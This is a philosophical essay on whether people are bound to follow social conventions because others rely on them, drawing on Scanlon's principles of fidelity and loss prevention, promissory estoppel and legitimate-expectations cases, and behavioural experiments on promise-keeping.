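- Loss prevention: if someone has intentionally or negligently led another person to expect him to do something, and has good reason to think she will lose significantly if he doesn't, he must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.
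- Fidelity: if A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do X, then A must do X unless B agrees otherwise or A has some special justification. The principle applies only if A knows that B wants to be assured of X, acts in order to give that assurance and has good reason to think she has succeeded. All this must also be out in the open, so that each knows what the other knows.

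None of these principles refers to a practice of promising. In one of Scanlon's examples, a hunter's spear has landed across a river, near a stranger whose boomerang has landed on the hunter's side. The hunter leads the stranger to believe that he will return the boomerang if he gets his spear back. The stranger throws the spear across, and the hunter leaves without returning the boomerang. The hunter has wronged the stranger even if neither of them has ever heard of a promise.

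Someone can often meet a duty to prevent loss by giving a timely warning or paying for the damage, but fidelity requires a person to do what she promised unless the other person releases her. The argument about conventions rests mainly on loss prevention. A driver has not spoken to the pedestrian, doesn't know whether she wants assurance and has not tried to reassure her, so he meets hardly any of the conditions for fidelity. He has to follow the convention only if there is no other reasonable way to keep her safe, which is why the argument needs premise 4.

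Principles about induced expectations also help identify who has been wronged, which Lewis's account of convention did not explain. Someone who breaks a promise owes an apology to the person she made it to, and only that person can forgive her. As van Roojen points out in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, if the wrong were only the exploitation of a useful practice, everyone who upheld the practice would have the same complaint. Similarly, an injured pedestrian has a complaint against the driver that other road users lack.

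### Kant's neighbours

The Conversation's *the ideas of Kant* reports a claim that Immanuel Kant's routine was so regular that his neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. Suppose one neighbour did so, and one afternoon Kant stayed in to finish a book. The neighbour set his clock wrong and missed a coach. He had good evidence for relying on Kant's routine, and he suffered a loss because Kant changed it, but Kant owed him nothing.

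MacCormick described a similar case, in which a student applies to a university to do research with Dr Jekyll. Jekyll, who doesn't know this, recommends that the university admit him, then takes a post elsewhere before the student arrives. MacCormick concluded that reliance alone ordinarily has no moral importance. He thought the case would have been quite different if Jekyll had intentionally or knowingly induced the student to rely on him.

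Knowing that others rely on you doesn't seem to be enough to create a duty, though. Suppose Kant learns that his neighbours set their clocks by his walk, and he keeps walking. He now knows that each walk encourages them to rely on him, but he is surely still free to stay at home. At most, we might ask him to warn a neighbour if he learns that she times her medicine by his walk. If he had a duty to keep walking, his neighbours would control his afternoons merely because they had found a use for his walks, even though they could look at the church clock instead.

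Unlike Kant, a driver takes part in an arrangement that exists so that road users can rely on one another, and he relies on the others at every bend. Keeping right takes him almost no effort, and they have no other way to know which side he will use, whereas Kant's neighbours could check the church clock. Kant would have taken his walk whatever his neighbours expected, so it was a habit rather than a convention.

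Reliance can therefore be reasonable in two senses. A person may have good grounds for predicting what someone will do. She may also be justified in making plans that leave him to bear the consequences if he changes his mind. Kant's neighbours had good grounds for their prediction, but they were not justified in leaving him to bear those consequences. Premise 1 is plausible only if "reasonable" includes the second sense. The Kant case excludes reliance on other people's private habits from the argument, but it does not affect the road example.

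A newcomer raises a different problem for premise 2. A driver who has just come off the ferry from a country that keeps left has not helped to make anyone's reliance reasonable, yet he must keep right. He must not endanger people whether or not he encouraged them to trust him, so we don't need to argue that by joining the traffic he presents himself as a driver who will follow the rule. He has to brake even for a pedestrian who steps out without looking, though nobody invited her to do so. In Monti's version of the driving case, the convention makes it dangerous to drive on the left, and people already have a duty not to put lives at risk. Reliance explains much of the danger, but the driver's duty doesn't depend on who encouraged that reliance. Encouragement matters more for losses that people are normally free to cause one another, such as losses from plans that no longer make sense, so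 the family that sold its sandbags needs premise 1 more than the pedestrian does.

### The circularity objection

If reasonable reliance requires more than a good prediction, we need to know what else it requires. Saying that drivers may count on one another because each has a duty to keep right would make the argument circular, since it was supposed to derive that duty from their reliance.

In *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003), Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argue that Scanlon's theory of promising is circular. Suppose Anna promises to help Ben move house. On Scanlon's account, Ben can be confident that she will come because he knows the principle of fidelity would make it wrong for her not to. But the principle requires her to come only if she has already led him to expect her. Ben therefore needs some other reason to expect her before the principle can apply. Kolodny and Wallace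 find that reason in the social practice of promising. People have a duty to do their part in upholding a just and beneficial practice, so Ben can expect Anna to come, and the principle of fidelity then strengthens both her obligation and his confidence.

Van Roojen replies that the principle of fidelity doesn't require any of its conditions to hold before the others, so they could all come to hold at once. He thinks the real worry is about Ben's grounds for believing that Anna will come. If that belief is justified only once Ben holds it, it looks like wishful thinking. Van Roojen argues that this can still be a respectable way to reason, and that appeals to a practice face their own regress. The people who made the first promises had no practice to uphold, so on the practice view they had no duty to keep them and were mistaken if they thought they did. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the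 Assurance Conception of Promising*, also defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity, but objects that his theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises.

The answer is easier on the road. I can expect an oncoming driver to keep right because he wants to stay alive and has presumably kept right until now, and neither reason assumes that he has a duty. Once people rely on one another, a duty can arise and make their expectations firmer. That extra confidence may matter, because in the driving game a weak tendency to keep right was not enough to make going out worthwhile.

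Property is harder, because a stranger who would like my coat has an interest in taking it. I may count on him to leave it alone because he fears punishment or thinks that taking it would be wrong. Hume's claim that the rule comes before the private injury therefore has more force here than on the road. A defender of the reliance argument can reply that the expectation requires only a belief in the duty, which might at first be false. Suppose customers in a town think they owe waiters a tip, and a waiter who learns this takes a job with low wages. When a customer then leaves without tipping, the waiter loses money because he relied on a common belief, even if the first customers to hold it were mistaken. This history is coherent, but it doesn't explain how those customers came to make the mistake, and van Roojen raises the same question about the first promisors.

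Still, the waiter needs more than a good prediction. Otherwise, anyone could impose duties on strangers by learning their habits and relying on them, as Kant's neighbours relied on his. We need some other reason why the waiter may leave customers to bear the cost if they stop tipping. Perhaps they knew that he accepted low wages because of the custom, and they went on enjoying the cheaper meals. This would explain his claim without assuming a duty to tip, but it also appeals to fairness. The circularity objection defeats the claim that reliance is reasonable because the duty already exists. If something else makes the reliance reasonable, the argument avoids the objection, but it applies to fewer cases and may no longer rest on reliance alone.

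### When one departure makes no difference

Premise 3 requires that a person's departure from the scheme cause a loss. This can easily happen on the road, but the village needs only about forty of its sixty households to turn up, so a family that sold its sandbags may be just as safe if its neighbour doesn't.

The neighbour might still worry that his absence could be decisive. It will be if exactly thirty-nine of the other fifty-nine households come. Suppose they decide independently and each is two-thirds likely to come. The chance of exactly thirty-nine is then about 11 per cent, high enough to take seriously when people's homes are at risk. If each is 90 per cent likely to come, the chance is about one in two million. So the more reliably the villagers follow the scheme, the weaker this reason for any one of them to dig becomes.

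In traffic, by contrast, when nearly everyone keeps right, people stop looking for cars on the left, so a single driver there may be more dangerous than he would be in a country with no settled rule. Where a scheme still works despite isolated departures, as in the village, premise 3 is usually false, and the reliance argument fails to show that each person has a duty to take part. It may still show that the villagers must not abandon the scheme together. Any duty on a household whose help isn't needed has to rest on fairness.

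### Giving a warning

If the duty rests on the loss people suffer by relying on us, it seems we can discharge it by telling them in time not to rely. While Jones still had time to reach the path, Macdonald could have shouted that he might not be able to hold the rope, and Jones would have run. Once Jones is halfway up the cliff, a warning that Macdonald is about to let go would not help him.

The same is true of less dramatic losses. Suppose a household in the village expects its neighbours to dig, so it spends £200 on spades in April and turns down £300 of paid work in May. If the neighbours say in March that they won't dig, the household need not lose anything. If they say so at the end of April, the household can still take the work, but it has already bought the spades. By June, a warning is too late to prevent any of the loss, so the neighbours must either dig or pay to prevent it. On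 the reliance argument, neighbours who withdraw in March have no duty to dig, though they may have other reasons to do so, and those who withdraw at the end of April may owe only a warning and £200.

A warning rarely helps on the road. A driver could paint "I keep left" on his bonnet, but the people he meets would have only a second or two to read it, and a pedestrian looking the other way would not see it. Even a warning that reaches everyone can leave them with a loss. Suppose a farmer tells the few families who use a lane that he will drive on the left from Monday. They can avoid a collision by pulling over whenever they see his truck or by staying at home. But they may have bought their houses because they could use the lane safely, and they would lose that despite the warning. Premise 4 is false only if the warning comes early enough for people to change their plans without losing much.

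Compensation is also sometimes enough. If a household pays a labourer to dig in its place, nobody who relied on the household has lost anything. Some neighbours may still think the family ought to have come in person, but the reliance argument doesn't support that complaint. The argument applies only where warnings and payments would not protect people adequately. That includes most ordinary driving but excludes many conventions about meetings or shared chores, where a message the day before is often enough.

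### Announcing that one will not conform

Monti turns the point about warnings into an objection to the reliance account. Most social conventions, he observes, bind a person even if she has announced that she won't conform. After the announcement, other people no longer expect her to conform, or are no longer justified in expecting it. If she still has the duty, it must come from something other than justified expectations. Monti offers this as an illustration of the account's difficulties and doesn't regard it as conclusive. His own view is that people become accountable for following a convention partly because they hold one another to it.

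He describes an apartment building whose residents hold one another to a rule against parties after 8 p.m. Suppose one resident, Ann, puts up a notice that her parties will now end at eleven. It seems that she still does wrong if they run past eight. A defender of the reliance argument can explain why she wrongs the neighbours who already live there. They signed leases and arranged their working hours while the rule was in force, so Ann's notice comes too late, as Macdonald's shout does when Jones is halfway up the rope.

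The defender can also say that an announcement sometimes does release a person. Suppose some friends have a convention of exchanging birthday presents, and one of them tells the others in January, before anyone has bought her anything, that she would rather stop. They may be disappointed, but she does not seem to wrong them by giving nothing in June. The reliance argument gives the right result here, unlike an account on which announcements never make a difference.

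But people can be bound even when nobody expected them to comply. In *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, Shiffrin (2007) gives the example of Hedda, who promises Harold that she won't tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing incident in his past. Scanlon had used a case like this to show that a promise can bind even if the other person can't act on it. In Shiffrin's version, Harold is also convinced that Hedda will gossip and tells her so, but she still has to keep the secret. In another example, Pal sincerely promises to repay a loan, but the lender, who has lent him money before, doesn't believe he will. Scanlon thought Pal should repay out of gratitude. Shiffrin finds this unconvincing because the lender has made clear that the money is not a gift. She also doubts that a public history of broken promises could free a person from the promises he makes now.

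Bad reputations raise the same problem for conventions. If everyone in the building knows that Ann ignores the rule, they don't expect her to follow it, so a duty based on their expectations would be weakest for the person who breaks the rule most often. Her neighbours might say that they are entitled to count on her whatever they predict, but this argument is again circular if they are entitled to do so because she has a duty to be quiet.

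The hardest case for the reliance argument is a tenant who moves in after reading Ann's notice. He has never expected her to stop at eight, and he took the flat knowing what her parties were like. We can suppose that noise at nine would not be wrong without the building's rule, so Ann isn't breaking a general duty to let people sleep. If she still owes him quiet after eight, as the other residents do, his reliance on her cannot be the reason.

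## Which kinds of reliance courts enforce and people honour

The reliance argument has two vaguely worded conditions. A person must have "invited" others' reliance or "helped to make it reasonable", and only following the scheme would protect those others "adequately". Courts have had to give both conditions a definite meaning in disputes over promises that were not contracts, and economists have run experiments on whether people keep promises because others expect them to. Both kinds of evidence can separate conditions that usually occur together, such as making a promise and being expected to keep it. But neither settles what people owe one another. Court rulings show what the state will enforce, and a judge may refuse to enforce a promise that its maker plainly ought to keep. Experiments show what people do or feel, and people can feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong.

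### Promises that people act on

Common-law courts normally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in exchange for it, which lawyers call consideration. Promissory estoppel is the main exception. According to Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, it grew out of American cases about gifts to churches and schools. A parishioner would promise $100 towards a meeting house, and the church would start building. The courts would hold him to his promise by treating the church's expense as consideration, although everyone knew the money was a gift. Samuel Williston, a contracts scholar, named the doctrine in 1920.

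The standard statement is section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American law that is not a statute but that many courts follow. It has four elements:

1. Someone makes a promise.
2. He should reasonably expect it to lead the other person, or a third party, to do something or refrain from doing something.
3. The promise does have that effect.
4. Enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice.

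Even then, the court may limit the remedy "as justice requires".

The facts of *Ricketts v. Scothorn*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided in 1898, closely fit the first three elements. In May 1891 John Ricketts gave his granddaughter Katie Scothorn, a bookkeeper in a store, a note promising her $2,000 on demand, with interest at 6 per cent a year. He told her that none of his other grandchildren worked and that she didn't have to either. She soon gave up her job. Ricketts paid one year's interest but died in 1894 without paying the rest, and his executor argued that the note was worthless because she had given nothing for it. The court agreed that the note was a gift and that Ricketts had not asked her to stop working. It still found for her, because he had intentionally led her to change her position for the worse.

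The fourth element is harder to satisfy. Scothorn had earned $10 a week and was out of work until September 1892, when her grandfather helped her find another job. She lost roughly seventy weeks' wages, or $700, and received $120 in interest, so about $580 more would have left her as well off as if he had never come to the store. But the court did not limit her to her lost wages. It barred the executor from arguing that she gave nothing for the note. That made the note an ordinary debt, and the court upheld her judgment.

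An earlier case in Alabama, *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, went the other way. In 1840 a man wrote to his brother's widow that if she came to see him he would give her a place to raise her family. She abandoned her home and moved some sixty miles with her children. He housed her comfortably for two years, then moved her to a poor house in the woods and finally told her to leave. A jury awarded her $200. Judge Ormond thought that the loss and inconvenience of moving were enough to support the promise, but his colleagues called the promise a mere gratuity and she got nothing. Their decision shows what Alabama courts would enforce at the time, but it is poor evidence that he had treated her acceptably.

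### Repaying the loss or keeping the promise

Fuller and Perdue (1936), in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, distinguished three things a court might protect when someone breaks a promise. An example from the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Remedies* reproduces, shows how much they can differ. A builder agrees to put up a building for $100,000 and expects to spend $90,000. The owner pays nothing in advance and backs out after the builder has spent $60,000, none of which he can salvage. The unfinished building is worth $40,000 to the owner.

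- The builder's restitution interest is $40,000, the benefit he has conferred on the owner.
- His reliance interest is $60,000, the amount he has spent.
- His expectation interest is $70,000, which covers his spending and the $10,000 profit he would have made.

Fuller and Perdue thought restitution was the strongest of these claims, because the owner has gained what the builder lost. They ranked reliance second. Expectation was the weakest, because a court that awards it "compensates" someone by giving him something he never had. They wanted to know why expectation is nevertheless the usual measure of damages for breach of contract.

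Fuller and Perdue justified expectation damages partly as a practical way to protect reliance. People who rely on a contract often do so in many small ways, including by passing up other offers, and can rarely prove them all. When a doctor charges the full fee for a missed appointment, the promised fee may stand in for the one he could have earned from another patient. Fuller and Perdue also argued that society wants people to rely on business agreements, and that people will hesitate to do so if they can recover only the losses they can prove. They compared this to fining a driver who goes through a stop light when no other vehicle is in sight. The fine protects nobody on that occasion, but applying the rule without exception prevents collisions and keeps traffic moving.

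This reasoning suits conventions better than the sums in *Ricketts* do. Drivers adjust to one another in more ways than anyone could list afterwards, and the benefit of a rule of the road is that people can rely on it without checking. The reasoning may also apply to the tenant who moved in after reading Ann's notice but never relied on her to stop her parties at eight. If exceptions would make everyone less confident in the rule, the residents could have good reason to hold Ann to it in every case. But a reason for having a strict rule does not show that Ann wronged this tenant in particular, any more than the driver at the empty junction wronged someone who wasn't there.

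Fuller and Perdue doubted that the reasoning extended to promises outside business. They reported an exchange at the American Law Institute, which drafts the Restatements, about an uncle who promises his nephew Johnny $1,000 to buy a car. Johnny buys one for $500. Asked how much the uncle would owe, Williston said $1,000, because a promise is either binding or it is not. His questioner, Mr Coudert, could not see why Johnny should get his car and $500 more. The revised Restatement is closer to Coudert's view. In one illustration, a distributor wrongly tells an applicant that a radio manufacturer has accepted him as a dealer and will send him at least thirty radios. The applicant spends $1,150 preparing to open and gets no radios. The distributor owes him the $1,150 but not the profit he would have made.

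Coudert's measure also explains why a household in the flood village could stop digging once it had paid for its neighbours' spades. If the household had promised to dig, it would owe the full value of its help under Williston's measure, even if the neighbours had spent less.

### Encouragement and silence

People who follow a convention seldom promise anything, so the most useful cases are those in which the defendant said little. In the High Court of Australia's *Waltons Stores (Interstate) Ltd. v. Maher* (1988), a retail company had to leave its premises in Nowra by mid-January 1984. It was negotiating a deal in which Mr and Mrs Maher would demolish a building on their land, build a shop to the company's specifications and lease it to the company. On 7 November 1983 the Mahers' solicitor warned that they could not finish in time without an agreement within a day or two. The company's solicitor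 replied that he expected his client to approve the latest changes and would say the next day if it did not. The company's solicitor raised no objection, so the Mahers signed their copy of the agreement, returned it and began work.

Waltons had begun to reconsider its strategy for country towns and told its solicitor to "go slow". By 10 December its local manager knew demolition was under way, but the company kept the signed document and said nothing until 19 January, when it withdrew. By then the Mahers had poured two-fifths of the concrete slab and laid more than half of the brickwork. Mr Maher testified that he would "of course" not have started if he had known the company might not sign.

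Two of the judges in the High Court of Australia, Mason and Wilson, held in a joint judgment that a person does not act unconscionably merely by failing to keep a promise on which someone has relied. Here, the company had also encouraged the Mahers to treat its signature as a formality, and it knew they were spending money on that assumption. It should have either completed the agreement or warned them that it had not made up its mind. Instead it stayed silent, which in the circumstances encouraged them to carry on.

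Kant knew, in one version of the example, that his neighbours set their clocks by his walk, and he still seemed free to stay at home. The company's position was different because the Mahers were building its shop, to its plans and its deadline, and a telephone call would have stopped them. Silence looks like a wrong when two sides share a project, one knows that the other's costs are mounting, and it could easily warn them. A household in the flood village could be in the same position. If it has decided to stop digging and sees the family next door dismantling the old embankment, it should at least warn them.

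Conduct can also give definite content to a vague promise. In *Harvey v. Dow*, a 2008 Maine case, a couple had often said that their children would have some of their land one day. Their daughter spent about $200,000 building a house on it. Her father agreed to the site, obtained the permit and did much of the construction, but after the family fell out her parents refused to give her a deed. The trial court thought their promises were too indefinite to enforce. Maine's highest court sent the case back because the trial judge should have considered the parents' actions along with their words.

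Reliance does not create an obligation, however, when the person relying knows that the other side has kept its freedom to withdraw. The Australian judges discussed *Humphreys Estate*, in which the Hong Kong government and a group of companies agreed in principle to exchange properties, "subject to contract". The government took possession of the companies' property and spent a substantial sum on it before the companies withdrew. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal, rejected the claim because the government had not shown that the companies encouraged it to believe they would not withdraw. For the same reason, John cannot insist on a lift from Harry, who had told him that he was only giving advice.

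Brennan, the third judge to consider the question at length, focused on how much a successful claimant should receive. He thought that estoppel exists to prevent the loss, and that a court should enforce a promise only as far as that requires. The defendant can therefore satisfy his obligation either by doing what he led the other person to expect or by sparing her the loss in some other way, which is close to Scanlon's principle of loss prevention. However, the court upheld an order for damages in place of the lease. Such damages need not equal the cost of the wasted building work, so in practice the line between protecting reliance and enforcing a promise was less sharp than Brennan suggested.

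English courts also look at whether a claimant has lost anything on balance. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Scott v Scott* (2025) summarises Adam Scott's claim, which relied on promises his father Richard made in 1995. One of the properties involved, Giantswood, rose sharply in value after the local council found it suitable for development, and Adam sold 35 acres of it for £8.75 million in 2021. The judge observed that Adam had already obtained more from Giantswood alone than Richard's wife and eighteen other children could possibly obtain from the estate, and the court dismissed the claim. Courts therefore weigh what someone gave up in reliance on a promise against what they gained, and the same should be true when people have benefited from a convention for years before it fails.

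### Public promises without proof of loss

English courts also hold public bodies to some of their promises under the doctrine of legitimate expectations. The leading case concerns Miss Coughlan, who was severely disabled by a road accident in 1971. In 1993 she and seven other patients agreed to move to a new facility, Mardon House, after the health authority assured them that they could live there for as long as they chose. Clayton (2003) recounts in *Legitimate Expectations, Policy, and the Principle of Consistency* that the authority decided to close Mardon House after a public consultation in 1998. The authority said that the home had become too expensive and was taking money from other services.

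In 1999 the Court of Appeal ruled in her favour. It held that breaking the promise was so unfair that it was an abuse of power, because the promise mattered greatly to her, keeping it would cost the authority only money, and the authority had not offered her another permanent home. But the court did not treat the promise as absolute. According to Legal Action Group's summary, *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*, the authority had neither taken full account of the patients' expectation nor shown that a public interest overrode it. A pro tanto obligation works in this way, since whoever wants to depart from it must justify doing so.

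In *R (Bibi) v Newham London Borough Council* (2001), a London council had told homeless families that they would have secure housing within eighteen months, because it wrongly believed that the law required this. Unlike Miss Coughlan, who had moved house, the families had not changed their plans in any way that left them worse off. The Court of Appeal still held that their expectation was legitimate and that the council had to take it into account, but it left the final decision to the council. Reliance would have strengthened the families' case but was not essential to it.

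In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments (1974), the International Court of Justice did not require reliance for a public declaration to bind a state. Australia and New Zealand had brought cases against France over its nuclear tests in the atmosphere above the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers announced publicly that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere. The court held that these announcements bound France, because a state that publicly declares what it will do, and intends to be bound, takes on a legal obligation even if no other state gives anything in return, accepts the declaration or responds to it. The court therefore decided that there was no longer a dispute to resolve.

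It based this rule on good faith. Other states may place confidence in such a declaration and so may insist that the state honour it. A defender of the reliance argument could say that the rule protects reliance in advance, much as the fine at the empty junction does. But the rule fits better with Raz's view that people can bind themselves simply by exercising a power to do so. It also hardly applies to ordinary conventions, because a driver who has always kept right has made no declaration and may never have thought about binding himself.

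Courts thus agree more about inducement than about loss. Every successful claimant's expectation came from something the other side had said or done, not simply from a prediction of its behaviour. But the test under section 90 is what the promisor should have expected others to do, whereas Brennan required that the promisor knew or intended that they would rely on him. A household that never noticed its neighbours selling their sandbags might be responsible under the first test but not the second. Brennan thought the whole point of estoppel was to prevent loss, but section 90 makes an exception for promises to charities, which bind without proof that anyone acted on them. When courts do not require loss, they rely on a definite promise or declaration, and most people who follow a convention have made neither.

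### Promises and expectations in experiments

Scanlon's theory and the cases about public promises both raise the question of whether people care about the promise or the expectation. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied this with a two-player game in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). The first player can stay out, in which case each receives $5. If she goes in, the second player either keeps $14 and leaves her with nothing, or takes $10 and gives her a five-in-six chance of $12. If she gets nothing, she can't tell whether he kept the $14 or she was unlucky, so he has less reason to fear her reproach.

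Among second players who could not communicate, 20 of 45 (44 per cent) chose the generous option. When second players could first send a written message to the first player, 28 of 42 (67 per cent) chose it, and many used the message to promise that they would. Players who thought that their partners expected generosity were also more likely to be generous. Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by guilt aversion, meaning that people dislike letting others down by falling short of what they believe those others expect.

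The correlation has another possible explanation. Someone who already intends to be generous may assume that his partner expects it, so that his intention causes the belief. And a promise both raises the other person's expectations and commits the speaker.

Christoph Vanberg separated these effects in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Pairs of participants exchanged messages, often promising to be generous, before the computer chose which of them would divide the money. In half of the cases, it then gave the divider a new partner. The divider learned of the switch and could see what someone else had promised the new partner, who didn't know they had been switched. The new partner's expectations were therefore as high as if the divider had made that promise himself.

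About 73 per cent of those who had made a promise were generous to the person they had made it to, but only about 54 per cent were generous when they faced someone whose similar expectations came from another person's promise. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word, apart from any wish to avoid disappointing others. This is evidence against the idea that people feel equally bound by an expectation whoever created it, and it fits the requirement that a person must have invited the reliance. It is weaker evidence about the newcomer off the ferry, because disappointed partners in Vanberg's game lost money but were not physically hurt.

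In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer instead kept the promise the same and varied how much the recipient could expect from it. They did this by changing the reliability of a random device that affected whether the promisor would be able to perform. When the device was more reliable, and recipients had more reason to expect performance, promisors who could perform did so more often. Expectations therefore affected behaviour. Ederer and Stremitzer proposed that they do so mainly when a promise supports them, which would explain why Vanberg's participants gave so little weight to expectations that somebody else had created.

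In a later study, *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation* (2019), Dorothee Mischkowski, Rebecca Stone and Stremitzer gave people written scenarios that varied the promise and the expectation independently. Respondents felt some duty to keep a promise even when the other person did not expect them to keep it, as Shiffrin thinks Hedda should. They also cared about expectations that no promise had produced, though less than about those that a promise had produced. Scenarios let researchers change one feature at a time, but respondents' answers cost them nothing, so the weaker effects may not survive when money is at stake.

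### Conventions that become norms

These experiments concern promises between two people, but conventions often arise without any promise. Francesco Guala and Luigi Mittone tested conventions directly in *How History and Convention Create Norms* (2010). Participants played a coordination game repeatedly, so that a shared pattern could develop, and later had a chance to earn more individually by departing from it. A history of successful coordination made them more willing to keep to the pattern and give up the extra money. This supports Gilbert's suspicion that Lewis's definition leaves something out, since Lewis holds that people conform because it serves their preferences, and here they would have earned more by departing.

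The result does not show why the players kept to the pattern. Some may have felt they owed it to the others, while some may have acted from habit or wanted to avoid reducing the others' earnings. We could distinguish these motives by letting a player announce early that she will depart from the pattern, so the rest can adjust without losing anything. If they still resented her, it could not be because she had caused them a loss. Their resentment would be closer to the neighbours' complaint when Ann puts up her notice and carries on with the party.

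## Other explanations of why established conventions bind

Ice on the road changes what a driver's duty of care requires, but it does not create a new duty. If the reliance argument is right, a convention seems to matter in much the same way. Monti asks whether a convention can ever do more than change the facts to which an existing duty applies. He calls a duty genuinely conventional if it is a duty to follow a convention and not just an application of some other duty.

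The puzzle depends on how Monti understands obligations and conventions. In his view, a person has an obligation to do something when someone else can appropriately demand it of her and blame her if she fails without excuse. A social convention exists when most members of a group regularly do something, demand it of one another, and believe that they are answerable for it partly because they make these demands. Unlike Lewis's definition, this one includes demands and does not require a coordination problem.

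He also relies on what the philosopher Mark Schroeder calls the Standard Model. A fact gives someone a reason to act in this way when three things are true:

1. She has a reason to do some further thing, such as keeping other people safe.
2. She does not have that reason just because of the fact. People had reason to keep one another safe before anyone drove on the right.
3. The fact explains why her action is a way of doing the further thing. Where others keep right, she keeps them safe by keeping right.

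In triggering, the fact works by causing changes in the world. In other cases, following the convention simply is the further thing. If everyone understands standing up as the formal way to honour a president, then people honour her by standing up. Either way, the duty comes from something other than the convention. The argument then runs:

1. An obligation is genuinely conventional only if a convention explains it in a way that does not follow the Standard Model.
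2. A convention can give people obligations only by giving them reasons to do what it requires. Monti calls this the Reasons Only Assumption.
3. A convention can give people such reasons only in ways that follow the Standard Model, since there is nothing valuable in conformity as such.
4. So no obligation is genuinely conventional.

This conclusion makes little difference on the road, where a driver must keep right whatever we call her duty. It matters more when no other duty seems to apply. Monti points out that if conventions bound people only by coordinating them, a mere habit would bind them just as firmly, because regular behaviour is enough to show everyone what to do. But if a building's residents merely happen to finish their parties by eight, a party that runs until nine seems to breach no duty, whereas it does if the residents hold one another to finishing by eight.

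Queues raise the same puzzle. In one town's post office, people customarily ask before going ahead of anyone else. Ten people are waiting at the only counter when the man at the front starts searching his bag for a form. Nina, who has used the post office every week for years, sees from the back that he will take a while. She walks past everyone, hands the clerk a prepaid parcel and leaves before he has found the form. Nobody else waits any longer as a result. Many people would say that Nina should have asked, though some will think she did nothing wrong. The reliance argument does not establish a duty to ask, because the others relied on the queue but lost nothing.

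### Doing one's fair share

In a 1955 essay, Hart proposed that people who restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from that restraint. The American political philosopher John Rawls developed this into the principle of fairness, which says that a person must do the part a practice's rules assign her if the practice is just and she has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. This principle is the most natural explanation of why a household in the flood village should dig even when enough others have turned up.

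Robert Nozick, a libertarian critic of the principle, imagined that your 364 neighbours set up a public address system and each entertains the neighbourhood for one day a year. You have enjoyed the broadcasts for 138 days and now it is your turn, but you do not seem to have a duty to give up the day. Rawls can reply that you never accepted the benefit, since you couldn't help hearing it. But *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* notes that requiring acceptance also stops the principle from explaining a duty to obey the law, because people have no chance to accept the benefits of a legal system. A household in the village cannot decline the channel's protection either. The political philosopher George Klosko drops the requirement for benefits that people need for a satisfactory life, which would presumably include flood protection but not neighbourhood entertainment.

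Monti doubts that fairness can explain conventions against harmless acts. Suppose a convention forbids people from crossing one another's land even when they would do no damage. I benefit because others keep off my land. But if my walking across a neighbour's field would not harm her, my staying off it does not benefit her, so it is hard to see how I could repay her that way.

He also thinks that fairness would let people choose how to reciprocate. In his example, neighbours clean the public park on the first Sunday of every month. A well-known artist uses the park every day but prefers to play football on Sundays, so he makes artworks around the neighbourhood instead. He gives up a good deal to do this, and his neighbours benefit more from it than they would from his cleaning. Some of them still blame him for staying away. They may be entitled to blame him, but not for failing to give anything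 back.

Hart's wording suggests an answer, because he thought people owed one another similar restraint, not a benefit of equal value. The artist's neighbours gave up the freedom to choose how they would help, and he has kept it. Nina has also kept a freedom that other customers gave up, since they must have passed up chances to slip in harmlessly on other days. On this reading she acts unfairly. But if nobody would have gained from her restraint, the others can complain only that she did not share a burden that was pointless on this occasion.

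It is also unclear who has the complaint. Suppose I promise either you or your sister that I will take you to the shop tomorrow, and then I stay at home. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* points out that I take unfair advantage of the practice of promising in both cases, but I wrong you in the first and your sister in the second. The paper solves this by returning to Hart, who was explaining rights as well as duties. People who take part in a practice contribute to it as well as benefit from it, and their contributions give them a claim to the benefits that its rules assign to them. The rules of a queue give each person a place, so Nina would have treated the people she passed unfairly.

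### When it would be good to be bound

Scanlon proposed a principle in *What We Owe to Each Other* that seems made for arbitrary conventions. His Principle of Established Practices has three conditions:

1. People need some principle to govern a kind of activity. Customers at a busy counter need an order of service.
2. Several different principles would do this in ways that no one could reasonably reject. The post office could use a line, numbered tickets or appointments.
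3. The community generally accepts one of them. In this town, it accepts the line.

When these conditions hold, it is wrong to violate the accepted principle. Scanlon wanted to explain how a principle that most people accept can bind everyone, even those who would have preferred a different one. A customer who would rather have numbered tickets must still respect the line. On this view, Nina does wrong because none of the conditions requires that a breach harm anyone.

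Monti asks what it means for a principle to "govern" an activity. If it means that people follow the principle and hold one another to it, then the need for order gives Nina a reason not to undermine the queue, but the queue will easily survive what she did. If it means that people are actually bound by the principle, then Scanlon seems to argue that they are bound because it would be good if they were. Monti thinks this is the wrong kind of reason. It might calm an angry city if a prisoner were guilty, but that doesn't show that he is. On this reading, general acceptance explains only why the residents of Ann's building would have to stop their parties at eight rather than ten, when either rule would be equally good. It doesn't explain why they are bound at all.

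Liam Murphy, in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, makes a similar objection to Raz's view that promises bind because it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves. He thinks philosophers who argue this way confuse morality with legislation. A legislature can sensibly ask what would happen if everyone followed a rule, because it can enforce the rule, but a person deciding what to do has no such power over everyone else.

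In Murphy's example, two farmers agree one Sunday that Kurt will work on Bert's harvest on Monday and Bert will return the favour on Tuesday. Later that Sunday, Kurt learns that his nephew can help him instead, so he calls off the deal. Bert has had no chance to make other arrangements and is no worse off than he was that morning. If we consider only the two farmers, it is in no way desirable for both of them that Kurt be bound. Anyone who thinks he is bound because that would be desirable has to appeal to the benefits of a general practice of promising.

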